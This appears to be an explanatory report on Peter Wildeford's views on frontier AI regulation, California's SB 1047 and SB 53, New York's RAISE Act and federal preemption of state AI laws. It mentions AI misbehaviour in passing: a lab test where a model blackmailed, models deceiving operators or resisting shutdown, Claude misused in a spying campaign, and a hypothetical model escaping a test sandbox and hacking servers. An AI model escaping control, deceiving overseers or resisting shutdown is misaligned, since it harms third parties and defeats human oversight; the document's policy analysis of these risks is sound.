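# Peter Wildeford on frontier AI regulation and state AI laws

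## Who Peter Wildeford is and why he wants AI regulated

Peter Wildeford is a forecaster and AI policy advocate in Washington, D.C. He is Head of Policy at the AI Policy Network (AIPN), which lobbies Congress about the dangers of very advanced AI, and he previously co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. During his time in Washington, there has been a dispute over what safety rules the companies building the most capable AI systems should have to follow, and whether states or only Congress may set them.

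California has been the main testing ground for state AI laws. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a first bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a narrower one, SB 53, a year later. Between the two decisions, the US House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate rejected the ban. Direct statements by Wildeford for or against any of these three measures are hard to find, but his general position is easier to document. He doubts that AI companies will police themselves and wants them to answer to outsiders. He has also proposed work on a law for investigating AI accidents, modelled on the rules for plane crashes.

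### How a bill becomes law, and what the terms mean

SB stands for Senate Bill. A California bill can start in either the Assembly or the Senate. It goes through committees and needs a majority in both houses before it reaches the governor, who can sign it, let it become law unsigned, or veto it. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it has not done so for more than forty years, so in practice the sponsor of a vetoed bill has to start again. According to the office of Senator Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a working group on frontier AI after that bill was vetoed. The group's report contributed to SB 53. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) called SB 53 a pared-back successor to SB 1047. Once the governor has signed a bill, the Secretary of State gives it a chapter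 number in that year's statutes. SB 53 became chapter 138 on 29 September 2025.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. SB 53 defines the term more precisely, as a model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies that train these models are called frontier developers, and the heaviest duties in SB 53 apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it will do when it finds them. A duty to publish this framework is a transparency requirement, which is less demanding than a duty to make the model safe.

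Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress usually does this by replacing state laws with a national standard (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A moratorium, in this debate, is a ban on enforcing state AI laws for a set number of years, with or without a federal rule to replace them. Senators struck the 2025 version from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 (Center for American Progress, 2025), but the argument over preemption continued. In August 2026, Knapp (2026) warned in *Congress needs an AI framework now* that this dispute could stop the FRONTIER Act from passing. The act is a bipartisan House bill on transparency, oversight and incident reporting for frontier AI. Knapp is not a neutral observer, having worked on the issue for the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for both state and federal safety laws.

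### From data science to advocacy

Wildeford spent five years in industry as a data scientist and software engineer. By 2023 he was co-chief executive of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence to do the most good. Much of what he posted on the movement's online forum in those years was about charities and how to run them, but one post from June 2022 is titled "Human survival is a policy choice".

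Wildeford made his name as a forecaster. He ranks in the top 20 on Metaculus, a website where people put probabilities on future events and build a track record, and he sat on its board in 2025. He thinks officials should forecast in numbers too. In an interview that year, he used the Bay of Pigs as an example. The Joint Chiefs gave the invasion of Cuba a "fair chance", meaning less than even odds, but President Kennedy thought they meant better odds. Wildeford also relies on the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that practised generalists can outdo specialists at putting numbers on hard questions, and that mixed teams do best. Wildeford's Metaculus ranking is good evidence of skill on questions that resolve within a few months or years, but nobody has a scored record on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

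At IAPS, where he was Chief Advisory Executive, Wildeford saw his job as helping a slow government keep up with a fast technology. He later moved to AIPN, most likely in the first half of 2026, so his statements from 2025 are those of a think-tank executive. The date matters because a think tank and a lobbying group have different reasons to speak. AI:AM, a live interview show, still listed him under IAPS for an appearance on 17 December 2025. His newsletter biography named IAPS as late as about March 2026, though such biographies are often out of date. The notes to the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology* list him as AIPN's Head of Policy, and the episode discusses Mythos, the Anthropic model announced in April 2026.

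AIPN is a non-profit that can lobby openly. Daniel Colson founded it alongside a separate research body, the AI Policy Institute. AIPN began federal lobbying in 2025. Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, counted $349,000 in reported lobbying over the first three quarters, which is a small sum in Washington. AIPN's lobbyists asked for tests of advanced models, transparency about them, liability standards, limits on the spread of dangerous models, and preparation for artificial general intelligence at defence and intelligence agencies. Legis1 matched this agenda to the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced models for government testing before release. Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* records that an outside firm AIPN hired lobbied explicitly on "uncontrolled superintelligence".

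All of that predates Wildeford's arrival, so it is evidence of what he signed up to, not of what he wrote. He describes AIPN in similar terms in a notice for the MATS research fellowship, calling it an organisation building bipartisan support for policies to prepare America for superintelligence. His old and new employers also have a good deal in common. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a trip to China that Mark Beall of AIPN and Karson Elmgren of IAPS took in spring 2026, with a colleague from a third institute, to discuss the risk that people lose control of AI.

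### Where he has set out his views

The most reliable sources are the signed and dated essays in Wildeford's newsletter, The Power Law. He appears to have started it in late January 2025, based on a post celebrating its first nine months, so it did not exist when California was debating SB 1047. He does not write all of it. Reletter's directory entry, *The Power Law*, names Oscar Delaney and Erich Grunewald of IAPS as co-authors, and Wildeford shared Grunewald's essay on computing power as a strategic resource from his own Bluesky account without a byline in the post. In late September 2025, while SB 53 awaited the governor's decision, the front page of Wildeford's *The Power Law* (2025) listed recent essays on chips, GPT-5, investment deals and superintelligence, but none on the bill.

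Wildeford's social media posts are first-hand and dated, but they are only a few lines long and omit most of his reasoning. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, he was discussing a new Anthropic model on Bluesky, but that proves little because he also posts often on X. His listed EA Forum posts run from 2021 to August 2024, and none has a title about SB 1047. He explains more of his reasoning in interviews but is less precise; he told one host in 2025 that he was "just winging it". Papers and lobbying filings from IAPS and AIPN are the positions of those organisations unless he put his name to them.

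### Why he thinks AI needs rules

Wildeford (2025) wrote on Bluesky on 9 September that "AI is not a normal technology." Normal tools, he said, do not deceive the people who operate them, blackmail anyone, refuse to go back into the toolbox or develop goals that nobody gave them. The phrase reverses the title of *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from that spring in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, and leave society time to adapt. Much of AI policy depends on who is right. If AI resembles electricity, lawmakers can mostly wait for harms to appear and then regulate the uses that cause them. But if AI systems can act against their operators, the danger begins with the developer, perhaps before any customer has used the product.

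When Wildeford wrote that post, much of the evidence for it came from laboratories. The best-known case of blackmail was an Anthropic test in which researchers placed the model in a fictional company and left it few other ways to reach its goal. Two months later he could point to an attack on real targets, though people were to blame for it. Hackers working for the Chinese state had tricked Anthropic's Claude into carrying out some 80 to 90 per cent of a spying campaign, and humans stepped in at only four to six key decisions.

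In his 2025 interview, Wildeford listed misuse of that sort first among AI's dangers, along with help for terrorists who want biological or chemical weapons. He also named loss of control over a rogue system, theft or sabotage of American AI by hostile states, war over the technology, concentration of power, surprises, and job losses. He was also hopeful, especially about medicine and science, and compared AI to fire, which heats homes but can burn them down. Cities have building codes as well as fire engines, and he remarked that the codes do not mean China will beat America at building apartments. The comparison fairly suggests that safety rules need not put America behind China. It is less helpful for deciding what the rules should say, because building codes draw on long experience of how buildings burn, and he called AI a very poorly understood technology in the same interview.

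He has been cautious about timing. In mid-2025 he discussed a finding by METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do. METR had found that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human professional would need, had been doubling about every seven months for six years. Wildeford took the trend seriously, but he noted that METR's tasks were tidy and gave agents quick feedback on their errors, while a lot of real work is messy and gives hardly any. He called 2025 a make-or-break year. If agents became useful for everyday chores by the end of it, he would expect fast progress, but if they were still poor, widespread effects on jobs might be decades off.

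"We're not getting AGI in 2027," Wildeford posted on 15 October 2025, adding that people who thought progress had halted were also wrong. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no settled definition, but a common one is AI that can do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people. On 2 November, after Anthropic and OpenAI had both spoken of automating science within three years, he judged that timeline too aggressive. He gave his own range, with 90 per cent confidence, as 4 to 20 years, or between late 2029 and late 2045.

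Those numbers are now a year old, and other forecasters have revised theirs since. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, a comparison from April 2026, shows Wildeford among several people who moved their AGI dates later during 2025. Everyone in it who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that ran the same comparison on its blog, linked two of those people's revisions to rapid progress at Anthropic. It is unclear from the commentary whether Wildeford also moved his date earlier, and its author had to adapt different definitions of AGI to fit one chart. His most recent clear figures are therefore from November 2025.

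His argument for regulation does not depend on the earliest dates in the range. He said in 2025 that people wear seat belts although a crash is unlikely, and that a government should prepare for a 5 per cent risk or even a 1 per cent one. This is a sound argument for preparing, but it does not show how soon a government needs to act. Someone who expects automated science in 2029 has much more reason to want a state law now than someone who expects it in 2045 and can wait several years for Congress to write a good national law.

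Wildeford worries most about superintelligence when he considers the companies racing to build it. In September 2025 he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares whose title states its thesis. The review's subtitle was "If you're not at least a little doomy about AI, you're not paying attention". In a post the next day, he conceded that Yudkowsky and Soares might be overconfident, but said that the dangers were still serious and that the AI companies' overconfidence mattered more. He wants officials to use probabilities instead of vague words, but he gave no probability for "a little doomy" in either post.

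The same distrust explains why he wants companies held to account. In November 2025 OpenAI said that obviously no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align them (make them pursue the goals people intend) and control them (stop them when they do not). Wildeford welcomed the statement but pointed to the company's record of acting on what it calls obvious. "Accountability will be key," he concluded, though he did not say what form it should take. He is more specific in his notice for MATS fellows, where he points out that after a plane crash the law preserves the wreckage and investigators can compel evidence, but when an AI system goes rogue, "the investigation runs at the pleasure of the company being investigated". He suggests that a fellow study the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, and work out what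 a similar law for AI could look like.

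## What Wildeford thinks AI developers should have to do

The accident law that Wildeford suggested would make AI companies hand over evidence when something goes wrong. Besides requiring disclosure like this, lawmakers can make companies take precautions or answer for harm. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, complained in a press release from the Office of Senator Wiener that AI companies face fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. A sandwich shop may have to display its hygiene grade, and it has to keep its meat cold and compensate any customers it poisons. SB 1047 would have put all three kinds of duty on AI developers, while SB 53 is almost entirely about disclosure.

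Wildeford has made no known statement on either bill, on third-party audits or on whistleblower rules. He has praised the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, and his general remarks suggest he wants more than disclosure.

### SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed

SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill targeted very large harms, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed in its analysis of the March 2024 draft: mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person. Under that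 draft, a dangerous ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had trained the model further.

The bill consisted mostly of precautions. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, developers would have had to test their models before and after launch and include a way to shut them down. They would also have had to publish a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

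The Attorney General could have sued a developer whose failings led to catastrophic harm. The law firm Fisher Phillips called this strict liability, which normally means paying for harm even if you were not careless. But liability under the final bill depended on whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used for training, or about $10 million for the cheapest model the bill covered.

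Anthropic was behind many of the late amendments, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*. The company had sent a letter offering to support the bill if legislators changed it. Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the whole text, thought the compromises somewhat weakened the bill's protections but that many of the changes improved it.

Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047* reports that the bill passed the Senate 32 to 1 and the Assembly 48 to 16. Newsom then vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models by size rather than by use, so a small model used for risky decisions would have escaped the law while a large one used for harmless work would have faced strict rules. The law firm Linklaters reported in *A delicate balance* that he agreed with Wiener that AI needed safety protocols, but wanted regulation to rest on empirical evidence and science.

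Newsom's point about size applies well to everyday harms, such as a small program that unfairly rejects job applicants. It is weaker for the harms in SB 1047, because the skills needed to hack infrastructure or design a weapon have tended to appear first in the largest models. Newsom later signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold.

Industry pressure probably contributed to the veto too. Zeff (2025) reports in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* that technology leaders had campaigned fiercely against the bill, and that a San Francisco hacker house celebrated with a "SB 1047 Veto Party". In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations.

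### SB 53, the law California has now

Newsom's working group on frontier AI published its final report in June 2025. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group still recommended much of what Newsom had vetoed, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that September, but its report hardly discussed legal liability. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the resulting bill, SB 53, as "very light-touch".

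Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and update it every year, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). The framework must cover risks from models that only the company's own staff use. When a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report on the model's uses and limits. Large developers must also include what their risk assessments found and how far outside evaluators took part.

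The law covers catastrophic risks, which MultiState (2025) summarised as incidents that injure 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. These include harm from a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" (the law, quoted in The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*). Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 53*.

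Employees who work on these risks can report serious dangers or breaches of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, and the company must not punish them for it. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

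| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Testing | Required before and after launch | Company describes its own tests |
| Shutdown mechanism | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
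| Liability for catastrophic harm | Attorney General could sue | Nothing beyond existing law |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10 per cent of training compute costs | $1 million |

Some of these cuts were made when SB 53 was already before the legislature. Earlier drafts would have required independent audits from 2030, covered companies with more than $100 million in revenue and allowed fines of up to $10 million. The final amendments also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's definitions by regulation, according to the California Legislature's analysis. For the smallest company with the full set of duties, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, so bad publicity is likely to worry it more.

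### The RAISE Act and Wildeford's endorsement of its sponsor

New York was considering its own frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, when Newsom signed SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compared the two. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to changes that brought it close to SB 53, although New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

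Alex Bores, its sponsor in the Assembly, ran for Congress in 2026. Before the primary, Wildeford urged other effective altruists to contact friends in the district, writing that Bores had "championed and fought very hard for the NY RAISE Act" and would make AI safety his top issue. Wildeford had met Bores a few times and vouched for his understanding of AI safety. He also liked Bores's views on animal welfare.

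This is the clearest evidence that Wildeford supports state laws on frontier AI, but he was endorsing a candidate and did not discuss what the act requires. Bores had fought for the stronger version, so Wildeford may have liked the ban on risky releases, or he may simply have wanted a capable ally in Congress.

His other remarks are about what governments should do. In his 2025 interview he defended an IAPS proposal for a Rapid Emerging Assessment Council for Threats, a group of experts whom officials could convene when a new AI danger appeared. He compared AI with fire, likening the council to a fire engine and precautions to building codes, but he did not say what building codes for AI should contain. IAPS had separately asked the White House for stronger testing of AI models, though this may not be Wildeford's own view.

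Wildeford has also discussed a pause in AI development, which would restrict companies far more than SB 53 does. In a 2026 forum comment, he defended limits on chip exports to China, arguing that China would agree to a mutual pause only if it was losing the race. He was discussing how to negotiate a pause and did not call for one there.

### The case for making companies disclose

Wildeford has not set out a full argument for transparency requirements, but his statements contain most of one. It starts with his view that AI systems can act against their operators, which means a model may be dangerous before its developer releases it.

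The government would then have to respond to a danger that only the developer knows about. In the 2025 interview, Wildeford said it was "incredibly clear that the government needs to know what's going on with AI", and he wanted more technical experts in government who could understand the information.

Companies could volunteer this information, but Wildeford does not trust them to keep their promises under pressure. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI safety at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said she expected that companies would probably break their safety policies, at least in spirit, if AI became very dangerous within a few years, because they would not have time to prepare proper safeguards. Open Philanthropy was Transformer's main funder, as the publication disclosed. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, added that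 Anthropic had no plan for reaching the security that AGI would require by 2026, the date its chief executive had predicted for AGI.

If all of this is right, the law should compel companies to disclose what they know. But a company that breaks its promises may also write misleading reports, so someone outside the company has to be able to check them. Wildeford proposes investigators who can compel evidence, which would deal with this problem. SB 53 instead relies on its ban on false statements and on employees who are willing to speak up.

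### Does disclosure make anyone safer?

Under SB 53, a company can publish a weak safety framework, follow it exactly and still release a dangerous model, because the bill sets no minimum standard that would prevent this. After legislators removed the audits, Transformer judged that the bill was more "trust" than "verify", since the state would usually learn of a broken promise only if an insider reported it.

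Supporters can reply that a published promise is easier to enforce than a private one. Companies could previously abandon their voluntary commitments without breaking any law, but under SB 53 they can be fined for ignoring their frameworks. Published frameworks could also help people who sue after an accident. If most developers test for a danger and one does not, a jury can more easily conclude that that developer failed to take reasonable care.

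This is a good answer when a company breaks a strong promise, but it does little about a company that never made one. Lawsuits also come after the damage, and no payment would make up for the worst disasters Wildeford has in mind. His comparison with building codes suggests he would want safety standards as well as published plans, since a builder who publishes a policy on fire exits still has to install them.

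### Is the burden worth it?

Technology companies made the opposite complaint, that SB 53 required too much. In 2025 their lobbyists told Wiener's office that the bill would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Newsom that August to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, called OpenAI's interest in federal leadership disingenuous, because the company had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation.

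Other objections were narrower. *More on SB 53*, a post on the newsletter Out of Control, warned that an outsider could modify a company's model and so trigger new duties for the original developer. The writer thought one added sentence would fix this. The post also warned of serious side effects from the whistleblower rules and noted that California already protected whistleblowers in general.

The complaint about paperwork is not very convincing for the companies involved. Most already published safety policies and model reports, though inconsistently, and most had signed the European code, with Meta the main exception. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford to write these documents. Trade secrets are a more reasonable concern, and the law lets companies remove them from what they publish, but this makes the documents less useful to outsiders, who cannot see what was removed.

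Some critics also thought the dangers were too speculative to justify a law. Wildeford would presumably reply with his seat-belt argument. That argument works best when preparing places little burden on developers, as under SB 53. It would be less persuasive for SB 1047, under which a developer might have had to delay a valuable product because of a danger nobody had yet seen.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst and prominent critic of SB 1047, took a similar position. Soon after the veto, he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed transparency measures in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. SB 53 partly follows this approach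 by using a revenue threshold.

Ball told Transformer that he was about 75 per cent confident SB 53 would become law by the end of September 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. Ball doubted that disclosures about biological risks would make ordinary Americans trust AI companies more, but said this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing." Speaking to Zeff, he called the bill a "victory for reasonable voices". His support shows that people can favour disclosure without being as worried about AI as Wildeford is. Ball and Wildeford are more likely to disagree over required precautions and liability, where Ball opposed SB 1047 and Wildeford's position is unknown.

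### If a model broke out of a test

Suppose a large developer is testing an unreleased model on computers that are meant to be cut off from the internet. The model finds a way onto the internet and breaks into another company's servers. Staff shut the model down the next day, and nobody is hurt.

The developer's published framework should already explain how it manages the risk of a model getting around human oversight, even during internal use. If the company did not use the safeguards it promised, the Attorney General could seek a fine. But SB 53 does not specify how to isolate a test computer or when a test is too dangerous to run, so the company makes those decisions.

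It might not have to file an incident report at all. Under the law, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said late amendments had narrowed some reportable incidents to those that caused actual harm. A break-in that only damaged computers would count if it caused more than $1 billion in losses.

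The company would also have to report the escape if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count. The company would have 15 days from discovering a reportable incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident threatened imminent death or serious injury, the company would have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

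If the escape did not qualify, the state might still learn of it from the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers send to the same office, normally every three months. The public might read about it in a transparency report, but the company would have to publish one only if it later released the model. An employee could report the escape to the Attorney General, but only with reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law or that its activities posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

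The company would therefore be the first to judge whether its own accident was reportable. It would also decide how thoroughly to investigate, which closely resembles the problem Wildeford described in his notice for MATS fellows.

### SB 53's first year

Something similar happened several times in 2026. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) write that badly designed tests of unreleased models led to cyberattacks over the summer on companies such as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. They cite a report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of experiments that had gone wrong. Many of these incidents may have been minor, and the figure does not show how many involved a model escaping.

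SB 53 had been in force since 1 January but did not prevent these attacks. The companies may still have complied with it, because the law lets them design their own tests. MacCarthy and Beier concluded that lawmakers should regulate the development process itself, which would mean requiring precautions before a model's release.

It is still hard to tell how well companies have complied. Incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential, and the law does not require the office to publish anonymous yearly summaries until 2027. A lawsuit by the Attorney General would be public, but a decision not to sue might never become public. Few reports could mean either that there were few serious incidents or that companies had read the definition narrowly.

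Legislators in other states, Michigan, Massachusetts and Illinois, have taken up similar bills without waiting for the results, The New Republic reported. Wiener said in 2026 that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He has since won a seat in Congress, and on 3 December he called for "very strong action" on AI there, according to Lotz's *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (2026).

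## Why Wildeford opposed a federal ban on state AI laws

In May 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The ban would have made SB 53 unenforceable, and the Senate debated it for nearly six weeks. Wildeford has made no known public statement or forecast about this moratorium or the later attempts at preemption. His opposition to the ban is an inference from his distrust of AI companies and his support for the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. The inference is fairly safe for the 2025 moratorium, which would have suspended state rules without replacing them, but much weaker for a June 2026 proposal that would give developers federal duties in exchange.

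### The 2025 moratorium

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, suggested a federal ban on state AI laws in a 2024 paper. He drew on a 1998 law that barred states and cities from taxing internet transactions, according to the institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. The ban appeared in President Trump's budget bill on a Sunday night in May 2025, as part of a provision to upgrade the Commerce Department's computers. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 29 to 24 along party lines on 14 May, and the full House narrowly passed the bill on 22 May, the National Law Review reported.

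A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other bills need 60 votes to end debate. But the Byrd rule lets senators strike provisions that have little to do with the budget, and a ban on enforcing state AI laws was an obvious target. In June the Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the ban to make compliance a condition of federal broadband grants, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* put the new money at $500 million, in a programme worth $42.5 billion.

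The rewritten ban survived the Byrd rule, but Republican support was falling. On 29 June Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, its main backer in the Senate, agreed on a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. They cut the ban to five years and tried to exempt laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and the use of people's names, voices and likenesses. That evening Arnold and Bullock (2025) warned in *The AI Moratorium* that the new wording seemed not to protect the laws its drafters wanted to exempt. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, saying Congress could not block states from protecting their citizens until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy.

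Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the ban, Cruz could lose only three Republican votes. Several Republicans objected that it would endanger jobs, infringe states' rights and allow deepfakes to spread, CalMatters (2025) reported. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The real margin was probably much smaller. Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, said Republican leaders had arranged a show of unity before the vote on the whole budget, and that opponents of the moratorium had won very narrowly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted Chilson in *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB*, saw no reason to doubt this. Mowshowitz wrote that Thom Tillis, the one dissenter, was voting against every amendment on principle.

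Mowshowitz also noticed that hardly anyone had mentioned catastrophic risk. The Republicans who blocked the ban talked about big technology companies, children, copyright and bias against conservatives. He presumed that fears about advanced AI had some background influence, but Wildeford's main concerns played little visible part in the defeat.

### What Wildeford's views imply about a ban

Much of an argument against the moratorium follows from Wildeford's general views. If he is right that AI systems can act against their operators and that companies may break their safety promises under pressure, someone needs the legal power to make companies disclose dangers. In mid-2025 Congress had passed no such law for frontier AI, while legislators in California and New York were working on bills. Blocking state laws would therefore have left developers to regulate themselves.

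His forecasts strengthen the argument. In November 2025 he gave a range for automated science that begins in late 2029. A ten-year ban would have lasted until July 2035, more than five years into that range, and the five-year version until mid-2030. He made this forecast after the Senate vote, so it is not evidence of what he thought about the ban at the time.

Wildeford has also called government slow, but he meant government in general and did not compare Congress with the states. None of his known remarks relies on states' rights or on the lack of a federal replacement. His argument also depends on state laws reducing the danger enough to be worth defending, which he has not tried to show. SB 53 lets companies design their own tests, so someone could share all his fears and still think suspending it would do little harm.

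Wildeford's comparisons to building codes and air accident investigation point to different regulators. American states and cities adopt their own building codes, often from a shared model, and builders cope with the differences. A federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates air accidents, and he suggests studying it for an AI law. He was not discussing preemption in either case, but accident investigation is his most specific proposal. That suggests he would welcome a strong federal law, which Congress could pass without overriding the states.

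AIPN has no known position on preemption either. It lobbies Congress for federal testing of advanced models, and it could pursue that goal by defending state laws or by accepting preemption in exchange for federal testing.

### The case for one national rule

A company usually trains a model once and sells it in every state. If California makes the company change the model or delay its release, that also affects customers in Ohio, who have no vote in California. Thierer made a version of this argument to a House committee in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*. Courts can already strike down a state law if its costs to interstate commerce substantially outweigh its benefits at home, but he wanted Congress to act without waiting for them. He added that AI has strong economies of scale, so dividing the market would make products less useful. Some Democrats, including Colorado's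 governor, agreed with him about preemption.

State laws could also hurt small companies most, because start-ups, unlike large developers, cannot afford lawyers to follow fifty sets of rules. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, Thierer counted more than 1,000 pending AI measures and warned that they would discourage new businesses. He pointed out that the moratorium would still have let states pass technology-neutral rules, which treat AI like any other product.

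Another argument for preemption is competition with China. OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to preempt state laws that risked "bogging down innovation" and weakening America's lead, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). If AI will decide which country is stronger, even a modest delay could hurt the United States. A coalition letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), combined concerns about security and conflicting rules. Its signatories asked only for temporary preemption while Congress developed a lasting framework.

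Critics answered that the patchwork was much smaller than the number of bills suggested. Of the 1,136 AI bills that states considered in 2025, 136 became law and only 26 of those directly regulated AI companies, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus*. This is a good reply to the figure of 1,000, but 26 new laws a year could still grow into a patchwork, and one badly written law in California might do more damage than twenty elsewhere. Frontier developers face less of a patchwork than most, since New York changed the RAISE Act to resemble SB 53. Start-ups have little to fear from SB 53 because its heaviest duties apply only to large companies.

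The Carnegie Endowment found that Congress has rarely preempted state laws just because they differed. The industry also had to form a truly national market, in which economies of scale mattered more than local choice. Congress often acted quickly when states went too far, and Mowshowitz thought it could do so again with AI. He argued that because the moratorium would have blocked existing laws as well as new ones, Congress could just as well wait until a state law caused trouble and override it then.

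Frontier AI probably meets Carnegie's test, since the same few models are sold everywhere. That is a strong argument for a single federal standard, but the moratorium did not include such a standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, accepted that preemption could in principle make rules more consistent and simplify compliance, but objected that the moratorium would leave a regulatory vacuum.

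The argument about China is strongest against rules that delay a model's release. It is weak against SB 53, because publishing a safety framework costs very little compared with training a frontier model. Wildeford's comparison with building codes applies to SB 53, although he made it about safety rules in general.

Other opponents argued from states' rights, but many of them would have accepted a good federal law. In *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a piece on the New York State Senate's website, state legislators and the AI researcher Gary Marcus warned that the party in power in Washington could use the same method to override states on other issues. They would have welcomed a federal AI law "with teeth", but thought one unlikely. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* also defended state laws because Congress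 had done almost nothing. These objections would be much weaker if Congress passed strong rules.

### The defence bill and Trump's executive order

Supporters tried again within five months. On 17 November 2025, news broke that House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to the Center for American Progress. Reason (2025) reported that Trump urged them to do so or to pass a separate bill, and that he called for one federal standard to keep America ahead of China. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that a defence bill needs Democratic votes in the Senate. Congress passed the defence bill that December without preemption.

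Trump had already acted on his own by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December, which set up a group at the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Trump's advisers were to draft a preemption law for Congress that would spare state rules on child safety, data centres and governments' own purchases of AI, according to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*.

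A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026 as planned. Federal agencies were also slow to carry out the order. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) complained that the Commerce Department still had not published its evaluation of state laws by June. The Federal Communications Commission was supposed to consider a national disclosure standard after that evaluation, so it could not start.

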